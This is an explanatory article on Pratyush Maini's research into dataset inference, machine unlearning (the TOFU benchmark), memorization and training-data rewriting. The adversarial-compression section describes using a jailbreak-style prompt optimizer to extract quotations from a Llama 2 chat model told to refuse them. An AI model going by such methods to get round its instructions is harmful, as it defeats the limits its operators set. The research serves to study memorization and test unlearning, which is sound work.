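# Pratyush Maini on machine unlearning, synthetic data and safety pretraining

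## Who Pratyush Maini is, and how to test whether a model was trained on a dataset

Pratyush Maini is a machine learning researcher who studies what models learn from their training data and how developers should prepare that data. He has a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, according to the NS Foundation's profile *Pratyush Maini*. In an April 2026 copy of his website, he describes himself as a PhD candidate at Carnegie Mellon University under Zico Kolter and Zachary Lipton, and as a "founding member" of DatologyAI, a data-curation company where he has also worked on synthetic data (model-written training text).

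His early work dealt with a different weakness of neural networks. An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels very slightly, and a defence against one kind of change may do little against another. Maini worked with Eric Wong and Kolter on classifiers that withstand several kinds of change at once. The dblp bibliography page *Pratyush Maini* lists their paper under the 2020 ICML conference.

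A language model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Developers then put the resulting base model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Models mostly learn general patterns from training, but they also store some specific examples. Researchers call this memorization, and an outsider can measure it even when it is faint.

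The measurement usually ends in a p-value. The tester starts from a null hypothesis, here that the developer did not train on the data in question, and works out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A p-value of 0.01 means one time in a hundred. It is not the probability that the developer is innocent. It is also only as good as the comparison behind it, and most of the trouble in this field comes from bad comparisons. (TOFU, Maini's later benchmark for removing learned information, relies on a similar statistical test.)

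### Distance from the decision boundary

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker who can query a model can tell if a given record was in its training data, a problem called membership inference. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, asked about a whole dataset instead. Maini did the work as an intern at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. He and his co-authors wanted to protect a model's owner, whose competitor might copy the model by querying it or by taking its training data.

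Their test depends on a classifier's decision boundary, the border in the space of possible inputs where the predicted label changes. Training pushes this boundary away from the training examples, so on average they lie farther from it than other examples do. The difference is tiny and noisy for a single example, but it can be clear when averaged over many.

The paper illustrates this with a toy model in which each input has some coordinates that carry the label and *D* more that are pure noise with variance σ². A linear classifier that passes once over the data adds every training example's noise to its weights. When the classifier sees a training example again, the example's noise is multiplied by the copy in the weights, which puts it farther from the decision boundary than a fresh example by *D*σ² on average. With 50,000 training examples and 900 noise coordinates, the paper calculates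 that membership inference on one example succeeds with probability 0.526, barely better than chance, while dataset inference succeeds almost every time.

In real networks, the distance has to be estimated. The method that worked best, Blind Walk, starts at an example, steps in a random direction until the model's label changes, and records how far it went. It does this 30 times per example. The owner trains a small regression network on distances from their own model to separate private training examples from public ones. They then apply it to distances from the suspect model and use a t-test to check whether the average scores of the two groups differ. The outcome is either "stolen" or "inconclusive", so the procedure cannot clear a suspect.

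On four image datasets, the owner could claim theft with more than 99% confidence while revealing only 50 training examples. Ten examples were enough for 95% confidence against most kinds of theft. Theft was harder to prove when the thief copied the model purely by querying it. In that case, on CIFAR100, Blind Walk gave p-values of around 0.1 with ten examples.

In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), Szyller, Zhang and colleagues found that the original check for false positives had been too easy, because its innocent model had trained on the same public data that the owner used to fit the regression. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 in half, gave one half to the "victim" and trained an innocent model on the other. With ten examples, the test flagged the innocent model at a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, and more examples made the false positive stronger. They also showed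 that a thief could escape detection by using adversarial training, which hardens a model against small input changes, on the stolen images. This gave p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR10 and 0.43 on CIFAR100, but lowered accuracy by 6 and 13 percentage points.

The false positives are the more damaging result, because two firms in the same narrow market may well hold similar data, perhaps from the same vendor, without either having stolen anything.

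### A test misled by dates

For language models, the tester measures how badly the model predicts a given text, using loss or the closely related perplexity. Training text should score slightly lower than other text. One prominent attack, Min-K% Prob, averages only over the least likely tokens (the word fragments that models process), so that predictable prose is not mistaken for training data.

The attack's inventors tested it on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages. They counted passages from before 2023 as members of the training data and later ones as non-members, since the models predate them. The attack reached an AUC of about 0.7. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

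Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, suspected that the attack was detecting when passages were written rather than whether the model had trained on them. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with known training and validation splits. On Wikipedia text from those splits, where members and non-members come from the same period, the AUC dropped to about 0.5. They then replaced WikiMIA's older passages with Wikipedia text from the validation split. Pythia had trained on neither this text nor WikiMIA's newer passages, yet the AUC was still 0.7, so the attack had been distinguishing older Wikipedia text from newer. Michael Duan and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion, and *Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) describes the attacks on language models that need less compute as often no better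 than random guessing.

The practice survived the warning. EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, gave a 2024 best paper award to an attack that corrects a model's token probabilities for how common each token is in ordinary text. Its authors evaluated it on PatentMIA, a set of patents that again separates members from non-members by date. Maini and Suri (2025), in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, put the attack through the same two checks. The full post, on the blog site of ICLR, another major conference, gives these figures for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters:

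- With members and non-members from the same Wikipedia distribution, the attack's AUC was 0.542. Plain loss managed 0.526. The award-winning paper had reported 0.7 and higher.
- With no members on either side, the right answer was 0.5. The attack scored 0.667 and plain loss 0.636.

Maini and Suri ran neither check on patents, so it remains an inference that dates produced the published scores, though a strong one, because most of the spurious effect appears even with plain loss. The UVA Security Research Group uses a better name, "distribution inference", for what such scores may measure. Maini and Suri also criticised the award itself, arguing that prizes for flawed work mislead the field about what counts as good evidence.

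### Many weak signals, one test

The 2024 paper's test combines evidence from many passages. Each passage may give a signal barely above chance, but a thousand together might show whether a model was trained on them. Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained a model on her book. She supplies a suspect set of published passages and a held-out set of passages the company cannot have had, such as unpublished drafts, from the same distribution. An arbiter with access to the model's loss then runs the test.

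The arbiter divides each set into a part A and a part B, then runs 52 membership attacks on every passage in part A. Some attacks use perplexity alone, some compare it with the perplexity after small edits to the text, and others compare it with a reference model's perplexity or with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the passage. The arbiter then fits a linear regression to find which scores separate the two sets. The regression is needed because no single attack worked everywhere. Synonym replacement, for example, did well on the Pile's philosophy papers but worse than chance on its medical abstracts. On part B, which was not used to fit the regression, the arbiter computes a weighted score for each passage and compares the two sets' average scores with a t-test.

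Maini and colleagues repeated this over ten random divisions and combined the ten p-values as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

They set the threshold at 0.1, which is stricter than it sounds because the combined value falls below 0.1 only if the ten separate values add up to roughly 0.1 or less.

On the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the test gave p-values below 0.1 for all 20 subsets of the Pile, often around 10⁻³⁰. To check for false positives, the team compared two halves of the validation data, and every p-value was above 0.1. (The paper's introduction gives the minimum as 0.5, but its results section supports only 0.1.) These comparisons used 500 examples per side instead of the 1,000 in the main runs, so they were somewhat less likely to detect a spurious difference. About 100 passages were enough to detect training on more than half of the subsets, and 1,000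 were enough for all of them. Larger models and duplicated training text gave stronger signals, as expected if memorization is the cause.

Many commercial services do not reveal the loss, so other groups have since worked on versions that need only the model's output. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents one that works if the developer used at least half of the samples. The method in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) finetunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and measures how far its output shifts on the rest. The shift is larger for data the model was originally trained on.

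### Finding a matching held-out set

Unlike the Pile, a novelist's papers don't come with a random split. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed how much this matters even in a nearly ideal case. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and finetuned a small Pythia model on 450. Then they ran the 2024 test on posts they had kept out of training, using other unused posts by the same blogger as the held-out set. The test should have been inconclusive, but it returned p-values of 0.002 or lower, falsely indicating that the model had been trained on the posts.

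Shuffling had removed any shift in dates, but each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so two random sets of posts still differed slightly. The difference tended to grow as the team sampled more passages per post. A classifier using only the text could barely tell the sets apart, with AUCs between 52% and 59%, but the difference was still enough for the dataset inference test to indicate training. Zhao and colleagues add that a dishonest author could exploit this by deliberately choosing a mismatched held-out set.

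They address this by generating the held-out set. The arbiter cuts the author's text into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them, and finetunes a generator (Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta) on some of them. It then splits each remaining snippet in two, and the generator writes a new ending from the beginning. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings the held-out set. A text classifier separated the two with an AUC of only 52.2%, compared with 99.0% when the team had GPT-4 paraphrase the originals.

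Even so, a small difference between human and machine text remains, and the arbiter has to correct for it. It compares two classifiers that distinguish real endings from generated ones. The first uses only the text, and the second also uses the suspect model's membership scores. Those scores should add nothing if the suspect model never trained on the author's work, so the arbiter tests whether the second classifier separates the pairs better than the first. Without this correction, the method returned p-values below 0.001 for both members and non-members.

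With it, the blogger's posts were classified correctly: the p-value was 0.01 for posts in the training data and 0.13 for the others. On 16 subsets of the Pile, p-values for training data were 0.04 or lower, and no non-member set fell below the threshold of 0.05. The margin is narrower than the paper's text suggests, because it puts all non-member p-values above 0.1, while four in the results table are between 0.06 and 0.09. At the 2024 paper's threshold of 0.1, four of the 16 non-member sets would have been wrongly identified as training data.

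Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, avoid the matching problem by acting before publication. An author has a language model rephrase each of their documents several times, with a different secret key for each version. At every step, the key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model favours green ones. This leaves a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice. The author publishes one version of each document and keeps the rest private. Later, the tester computes the suspect model's perplexity on each published document, subtracts the average over its private versions, and runs a paired t-test on the differences. If the developer trained on the published versions, their perplexity should be lower. Otherwise there should be no systematic gap, because all versions come from the same process and differ only in their keys.

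The team continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included watermarked versions of four test benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the total. The p-values were as follows (lower means stronger detection).

| Test | TriviaQA | ARC-C | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 test, private rephrasings as held-out set | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
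| 2024 test, unseen questions as held-out set | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| STAMP without watermarks | 0.02 | 0.0051 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| STAMP | 0.00012 | 0.00028 | 0.0007 | 0.0000066 |

According to the paper, watermarking gives an improvement of at least two orders of magnitude on every benchmark, but its figures support this only for TriviaQA and GSM8K. The improvement is about 18-fold on ARC-C and about 29-fold on MMLU. None of the checks for false positives found one, and the lowest p-value was 0.07, for a set of paper abstracts.

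STAMP has drawbacks that the synthetic method does not. It does not work for text that is already online, and authors must accept a machine's rewording of their prose. The team showed 40 rewritten abstracts to the people who wrote the originals, who judged 28 acceptable or better, 11 in need of minor edits and one in need of major edits. STAMP also requires token probabilities from the suspect model. The evidence for it comes from continued pretraining of a small model, so its performance on a large model trained from scratch is still unknown.

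### What a positive result could prove in a dispute

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise the sharpest published objection, which goes beyond mismatched samples. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, they argue that an accuser must show a low false-positive rate, meaning that the test would rarely give the same result if the developer had left the data out. Checking this directly would require retraining the model without the data, which no outsider can do. Success on Pythia and the Pile demonstrates a low rate there, but it is little evidence of a low rate for a commercial model with secret training data.

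Dataset inference tries to get round this with held-out text that could have appeared in place of the published text. Zhang and colleagues reply that once a text is published, other people write about it. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, she might equally have written about "Leo Osborne". A model whose developer carefully removed every page of the books from its training data would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. Comparing the published text with the unused draft would wrongly suggest that the model was trained on the books.

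They accept three kinds of proof. An author can plant a random string in the text, watermark the text, or get the model to reproduce long passages word for word. Testing for a random string requires no retraining. If the author draws the string at random from *N* candidates, and the draw did not influence the model, the chance that the planted string is among the model's *k* most familiar candidates is at most *k*/*N*.

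Rastogi and colleagues believe STAMP meets this standard. The private versions mean the same as the public one, so reviews and discussion of the work should make all of them equally familiar. That seems right for facts and names, but less clearly so for quotations, which copy the public wording, including its watermark. A positive STAMP result would therefore show that the published wording reached the training data, possibly through someone else's page. The objection applies more strongly to the synthetic method, because it compares what the author wrote with endings that nobody published or discussed.

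The recorded views on copyright are those of Maini and his co-authors jointly. The 2021 paper treated training data as the property of a company that builds models. By 2024, Maini and his colleagues sympathized instead with writers whose work such companies use, and warned that using it without credit or payment could discourage future creative work. They also argued that a creator's whole body of work is the natural unit for a claim, since a single paragraph carries little weight. The STAMP paper argues that outsiders need their own tools because developers have no obligation or incentive to disclose their pretraining data.

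In court, such a test could at most establish that a developer's training data contained the text. It could not settle the legal question of whether the developer had or needed a licence, and an inconclusive result would not show that the developer left the text out. As the 2024 paper concedes, the arbiter needs access to the model's loss. Until a law provides for that access, a company under suspicion can refuse to let anyone run the queries.

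## Removing learned information from a model and checking that it is gone

People who discover that a model was trained on their data may want that data removed, and privacy laws in Europe and California are starting to give them grounds to ask. The sure way to comply is to retrain the model without the data, but that is far too expensive for a large language model. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which the developer changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data (the forget set) while keeping what it learned from everything else (the retain set).

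It is hard to check whether unlearning has worked. A model that stops answering questions about a person may have lost the information, or it may still have it but no longer express it. The natural standard for comparison is a retain model, trained only on the retain set (the data to be kept), but a developer with the resources to train one would not need unlearning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented people as the ones to be forgotten.

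### Two hundred invented authors

TOFU stands for "Task of Fictitious Unlearning". GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors who do not exist. In a trial run with a simple prompt, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title. The team therefore fixed details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took title words from real books. A model can know these authors only from the benchmark, which works as follows:

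1. Finetune an existing model on all 4,000 pairs. This raised the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98.
2. Finetune another copy on the retain set only. This is cheap, because the model has just a few thousand short texts to learn.
3. Apply an unlearning method to the first model so that it forgets 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people). The computing cost may grow only in proportion to the forget set.
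4. Measure what the unlearned model can still do, and how closely it resembles the retain model on the forget set.

Model utility covers the first half of step 4. It combines three scores on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retain set, real authors and general world facts. The scores are the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one (ROUGE), and a rescaled version of the truth ratio, explained below. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, which a single low score reduces much more than it reduces an ordinary average. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

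The truth ratio compares wrong answers with the right one:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

The formula adjusts each probability for the length of the answer. It uses a reworded answer because finetuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. One question is about the genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one has the same sentence with "Romance" instead. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model trained on facts about her gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.10 and the right one 0.60. Its truth ratio is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A model never trained on those facts might give 0.30 to both, for a ratio of 1. If unlearning goes too far and pushes the right answer down to 0.05 while the wrong ones average 0.30, the ratio becomes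 6, which is also far from the ratio of a model never trained on those facts.

Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retain model on every forget-set question. For each model, the test plots the share of ratios that fall below each value, then measures the largest gap between the two curves. Unlike in dataset inference, where a low p-value was evidence of training, a high p-value is the good result here because it means the test did not detect a difference between the unlearned model and one that never saw the authors. The threshold for success is 0.05, and a model finetuned on everything scores about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% task.

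That bar is less strict for tasks with fewer questions, so passing them is weaker evidence of forgetting. By the formula in the paper's appendix, a gap of about 0.10 is enough to fail a model on the 10% task, which has 400 questions, but the gap must exceed 0.30 on the 1% task, which has 40.

### Four simple methods that failed

Maini and colleagues tried four methods on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5:

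- **Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model to make the forget-set answers less likely.
- **Gradient difference** does the same while continuing ordinary training on examples from the retain set.
- **KL minimization** also makes the forget-set answers less likely, but it penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain set.
- **Preference optimization** trains the model to answer forget-set questions with one of 100 versions of "I don't know", alongside ordinary training on the retain set.

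On the 1% task, none of them reached a p-value of 0.05. The p-values were all below 0.001 for Phi-1.5 and at most 0.01 for Llama. One reason may be that the models received at most ten updates, from five passes over 40 questions in batches of 32. But doubling the number of passes for Phi-1.5 did not help.

On the larger tasks, some models reached high forget quality but were no longer usable. When asked about one author's future plans, a Llama model produced "a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". Such a model can pass the forgetting test *because* it is broken, since it assigns about equally low probability to right and wrong answers, much as a retain model does. Forget quality therefore means little without a measure of utility.

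The damage also spread to related knowledge. When gradient difference removed 5% of the invented authors from Llama, the model's answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors declined less, and its answers about general facts hardly declined.

### Testing the tests

Other groups soon proposed more methods and more ways to score them. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), with Maini as last author, put nine methods and 16 measures into one software framework and released more than 450 models. They also tested how trustworthy 12 of the measures are, using TOFU's 10% task and a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

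Their first criterion was faithfulness, meaning how well a measure distinguishes models that have the knowledge from models that lack it. The team trained 30 models on the forget-set facts, sometimes reworded or rewritten as biographies. They trained another 30 without those facts, some of them on false answers or celebrity biographies instead. They scored a measure's faithfulness by its AUC for separating the two groups.

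The second criterion was robustness. In one test, the team takes a model that has forgotten, according to the measure, and stores its weights at lower precision (quantization). Quantization cannot teach the model anything, so if the measure now detects the knowledge, its first result was wrong. In another test, relearning, the team briefly finetunes both the unlearned model and a retain model on the forget set. If the retain model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, the measure gets 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because the unlearned model's larger gain suggests that it is recovering something rather than learning it afresh.

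| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (modified) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Membership inference by loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction Strength, the top-ranked metric, measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. If the model needs to see the first quarter, the score is 0.75.

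The truth ratio was the most faithful measure but did badly on relearning. Dorna and colleagues used a slightly different version from TOFU's. They divided the probability of the right answer by the summed probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so that more knowledge gives a higher score (0.86 for the model that has learned about Carmen Montenegro, 0.5 for the one that has not). They did not test forget quality, TOFU's headline number, so their work does not measure its reliability under relearning and quantization.

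They then ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of three scores: how little forget-set information the model retained, how closely it matched the retain model under membership inference attacks, and utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53, close to the retain model's 0.58. It treats each forget-set answer as a response to avoid and lowers its probability, with a loss that levels off as the answer becomes unlikely. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set, scored 0.52. Gradient difference came last with 0.009 because it unlearned so aggressively that membership inference attacks could easily distinguish the resulting model from a retain model.

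Without the membership scores, gradient difference goes from last to first, with 0.87, and SimNPO drops to sixth, with 0.49. The paper's table again gives the retain model 0.58, but the component scores beside it work out at 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods. A ranking in which the retain model, the ideal outcome, scores below six imperfect methods rewards excess forgetting, so the three-part version makes more sense. Dorna and colleagues leave open which ranking procedure is best.

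### Newer results, and what stays inside the model

TOFU is still widely used. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports results on TOFU's 1% and 5% tasks with the same two models as the original TOFU paper. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) adopts the measures OpenUnlearning recommends.

The newer methods do much better than the 2024 baselines. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), two older methods lose nearly all their utility on the 5% task with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while the paper's own method keeps about 72% on both the 5% and the 10% task. The paper measures forgetting with a different score from forget quality. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that a method named UNLEARN achieves significant forgetting at all three sizes with almost no loss of utility. But the survey describes forget quality as a comparison with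 the original model, while TOFU compares with the retain model, so this result is hard to compare with the others. The 10% task remains difficult. With models of one and three billion parameters, *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) found meaningful forget quality only for its own method and NPO, the predecessor of SimNPO.

All these scores depend on what a model outputs. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead examined the insides of 398 of the models OpenUnlearning released. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the author's name, and kept the cases where the model did not produce the name. They then used an interpretability tool to estimate which words the model's middle layers were leading towards, and checked whether part of the name was among the top ten.

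In 85% of the models, the name turned up more often than in the retain model, and for 73% the difference was statistically significant. On a scale where 0 is the retain model and 1 is the model before unlearning, the median was 0.69. The median for NPO was 0, but for models trained simply to answer "I don't know" it was 1.00, so the typical one had lost nothing by this measure.

Song and colleagues retrained some of the models on a few of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with more of this hidden access needed fewer steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70). But the score could not predict which facts would return, and its correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18 among models with forget quality above 0.01. The score is also a poor training target. When the team trained models to lower it, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back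 rose from 28% to 39%.

Unlearning sometimes worked. Some versions of gradient difference and RMU left little of the information accessible, and almost none of the facts returned. The same two methods with other settings allowed 70% to 80% of the facts to return, so the choice of method alone is a poor guide to whether a particular model has forgotten.

### How much a TOFU score is worth

The most direct criticism of such benchmarks came from another group at Carnegie Mellon. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) call them "weak measures of progress" and show that a small change to the prompts can upset the results. They put two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about an author the model should remember. A retain model gets the first wrong and the second right. The model trained by preference optimization refused to answer either.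 ECO, which first classifies each prompt as "forget" or "retain", answered both correctly in one example, revealing the forgotten author, but more often it refused both. Gradient ascent, the crudest method, was hardly affected, but its answers were worse to begin with.

Thaker and colleagues also tested TOFU with a filter that leaves the model unchanged, searches for the forgotten authors' names and substitutes a refusal. It was right on at least 99.7% of forget-set questions and all retain-set questions. This is a fair warning about accuracy scores, but it is less damaging to TOFU's own standard, because a retain model would make up an answer rather than refuse. They acknowledge that a fixed refusal does not match a retain model's behavior. The paired questions are the more serious problem, since ordinary users often ask about several people at once.

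OpenUnlearning accepts much of this. It tests models on reworded questions because TOFU's original evaluation reuses the training questions. Its list of limitations cites the position paper and calls for more realistic benchmarks.

Another objection is that TOFU's facts enter the model through finetuning, while a real person's details usually enter through pretraining, perhaps scattered over many documents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, compared TOFU with RWKU, a benchmark about real celebrities. They sampled 50 answers per question from each unlearned model and kept the one closest to the truth. Its similarity score often exceeded 0.80 for the celebrities but reached only around 0.60 for TOFU's fictional authors. They suggest that unlearning works better on TOFU because the unlearning method has access to the text from which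 the model learned the facts. They used different models for the two benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that TOFU is the easier problem.

Maini and colleagues had said from the start that using finetuned facts was a limitation, which they accepted because it made training the retain model practical. They also noted that TOFU provides an exact forget set and retain set, which are hard to find in practice, and that it covers forgetting everything about a person but not one fact or one kind of behaviour. Matching truth ratios, they added, are much weaker evidence than the formal definition of unlearning requires. Checking that definition would take many retrained models.

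### Memorization as compression

A benchmark with a retain model cannot settle whether a commercial model still contains a particular poem or article. For that, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, a team that included Maini, proposed a definition that needs no comparison model. A model has memorized a training text if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly. The measure is

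adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

and a ratio above 1 counts as memorization. If six tokens of gibberish bring out a 24-token sentence, the ratio is 4, and the missing information must have come from the model's weights. Requiring a short prompt rules out the trivial case in which the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it.

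The team searched for short prompts with an optimizer that attackers use to make models break their safety rules. The search begins with five random tokens and adjusts them for up to 200 steps. It then tries again with one token fewer after a success, or five more after a failure. It may miss the shortest prompt, so a high ratio is stronger evidence than a low one. As a check, the team tried random strings and news sentences published after the models' training, and the search never compressed either. It did compress almost half of a set of famous quotations on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

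The definition exposed several cases of apparent forgetting:

- The team told a Llama 2 chat model in its instructions not to give famous quotations, and it refused. A few optimized tokens still brought out the same quotation, and the number needed was nearly the same as without the instruction.
- They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget 5% of TOFU. After 16 steps the model could not complete a single forgotten answer exactly, yet a considerable share of the answers still compressed.
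- Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had published a version of Llama 2 that was meant to have forgotten Harry Potter. It still answered questions correctly in Russian. Prompts optimized to force an affirmative reply, without any hint of the answer, brought out 57% of the answers before unlearning and 50% after.

Schwarzschild and colleagues propose the ratio as a possible legal test, separate from whether a text was in the training data. Similarly, a comedian may learn from other people's jokes but not retell them as their own. The test detects only exact wording, so it would miss a model that reveals a private fact in different words, and a court would still have to choose the threshold.

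### Planning for removal during training

If removing memorized text after training is so unreliable, a developer could instead train the model so that the text is stored where it can be removed. Maini's work on this began with image classifiers. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), he, Saurabh Garg, Lipton and Kolter trained a network on one part of a dataset, then on another, and recorded when it began to misclassify examples from the first part. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones more slowly, which helps to separate errors in the data from unusual but valid cases.

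In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini and five co-authors studied where a network stores memorized examples. They often found them in a handful of neurons spread over several layers, whereas earlier work had pointed to the last layers. The team then controlled the location by keeping some neurons active for every example during training and others active only for particular examples. Switching off the second group after training removed most of the memorized examples.

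Gaurav Ghosal, Maini and Aditi Raghunathan brought the idea to language models in *Memorization Sinks*, presented at ICML in 2025. They found that when a model memorizes ordinary-sounding text, the memory becomes entangled with its general language ability, which helps explain why removing it later does so much damage. Their method gives each document its own set of "sink" neurons, which become active whenever the document recurs. These neurons store the repeated wording, while the shared neurons learn what documents have in common. After training, the developer can switch the sinks off. The method cannot help with models that already exist, and a fact that many different documents mention would probably be stored in the shared neurons.

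### What Maini expects of unlearning

Maini's views on unlearning appear in co-authored papers, so they are joint positions. The TOFU paper describes unlearning as most promising for private individuals who appear in only a few documents. It expresses doubt that forgetting a former president or a pop star has a clear meaning, and treats such cases as less important because these people are public figures. Maini and his co-authors think that telling a model in its prompt not to discuss someone gives no real privacy, because the weights stay the same.

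Dorna and colleagues call robust unlearning crucial wherever developers must guarantee privacy, safety or legal compliance. But the TOFU paper concluded that the methods of 2024 changed a model's output for specific prompts without removing the information, and it raised the same doubt about alignment training. It also argues that unlearning is likely to be difficult because machine learning methods are built to generalize, while forgetting one author requires a change that does not generalize. A model that unlearns invented biographies may start to get Barack Obama's biography wrong.

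## Rewriting and filtering web text for pretraining

Removing information from a trained model is hard, so developers have good reason to prepare the training data carefully. Much web text is of poor quality, and developers can improve a corpus by discarding weak documents, repeating good ones or having a model rewrite existing text. Maini has worked on all three methods, starting with images and captions.

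### When good data wears out

In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined 500 image-caption pairs from LAION, a public dataset for training models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions. In about a fifth of them, only printed text in the image matched the caption, as on a book cover. Such pairs teach a model to read rather than to recognize objects. The team's filter masks the text in each image, uses an existing CLIP model to score how well the rest fits the caption, and drops the lower-scoring half. On DataComp, a benchmark for data filters, it beat ordinary CLIP-score filtering by 6.5 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

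Goyal, Maini and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that how much data a filter should discard depends on how long the developer plans to train. They took 128 million image-caption pairs and kept the best 10% by LAION's criterion. When training covered 128 million examples in total, including repeats, the filtered data gave 7.5 points more accuracy than the whole pool. The unfiltered pool did better beyond about 450 million examples, when each filtered example had been used more than 30 times.

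They model the error after training on *n* examples as

error = *a* × *n*^*b* + *d*

where *d* is the error that no amount of data removes and *a* is a scaling constant. The exponent *b* is negative and measures how useful the data is: the further it lies below zero, the faster the error falls. Repetition weakens it. On pass *k* + 1 through the same data, the exponent is

*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of repeats that halves *b*.

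The best tenth of the data had an exponent *b* of −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth, the weakest they fitted, had −0.10. If, for illustration, the best tenth had a half-life of four passes, its exponent would be −0.18 on the first pass, then −0.15, −0.13, −0.11 and −0.09. By the fifth pass, it would be less useful than fresh examples from the fourth-best tenth. In the real data, the best tenth also became less useful than the fourth-best after the fourth pass.

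The team could predict a mixture's performance from the values for the single pools, without training on the mixture. Keeping the top 10% was best for training runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. They tested only image-text models at one batch size, and they do not know whether the values would hold for a pool 100 times larger. For text, they cite earlier work in which repeating data more than four times brought negligible gains, which makes rewriting attractive to a developer who runs short of good text.

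### Rephrasing the Web

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced a method they called WRAP, which Maini worked on as an intern at Apple. Rephrasing keeps a document's content but changes its style, as STAMP does to make its watermarked copies. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take passages of at most 300 tokens from C4, a cleaned web crawl of about 170 billion tokens. Longer passages tended to lose information in the rewriting.
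2. Prompt Mistral-7B, an open model, to rewrite them in a chosen style. The four styles were "easy" (for a toddler), "medium" (like Wikipedia), "hard" (terse and scholarly) and question-and-answer.
3. Remove stray introductions such as "Here's a paraphrase".
4. Mix rewritten and original text in equal parts, so that the new model also learns to handle typos and messy formatting.
5. Pretrain new models on the mixture. The team used sizes of 128 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

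The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for models of about 1.3 billion parameters.

| Training text | General understanding (8 tests) | Specialized knowledge (5 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C4 (85 billion tokens) | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| All of C4 (170 billion) | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| TinyLlama's corpus (1 trillion) | 47.4 | 45.6 |
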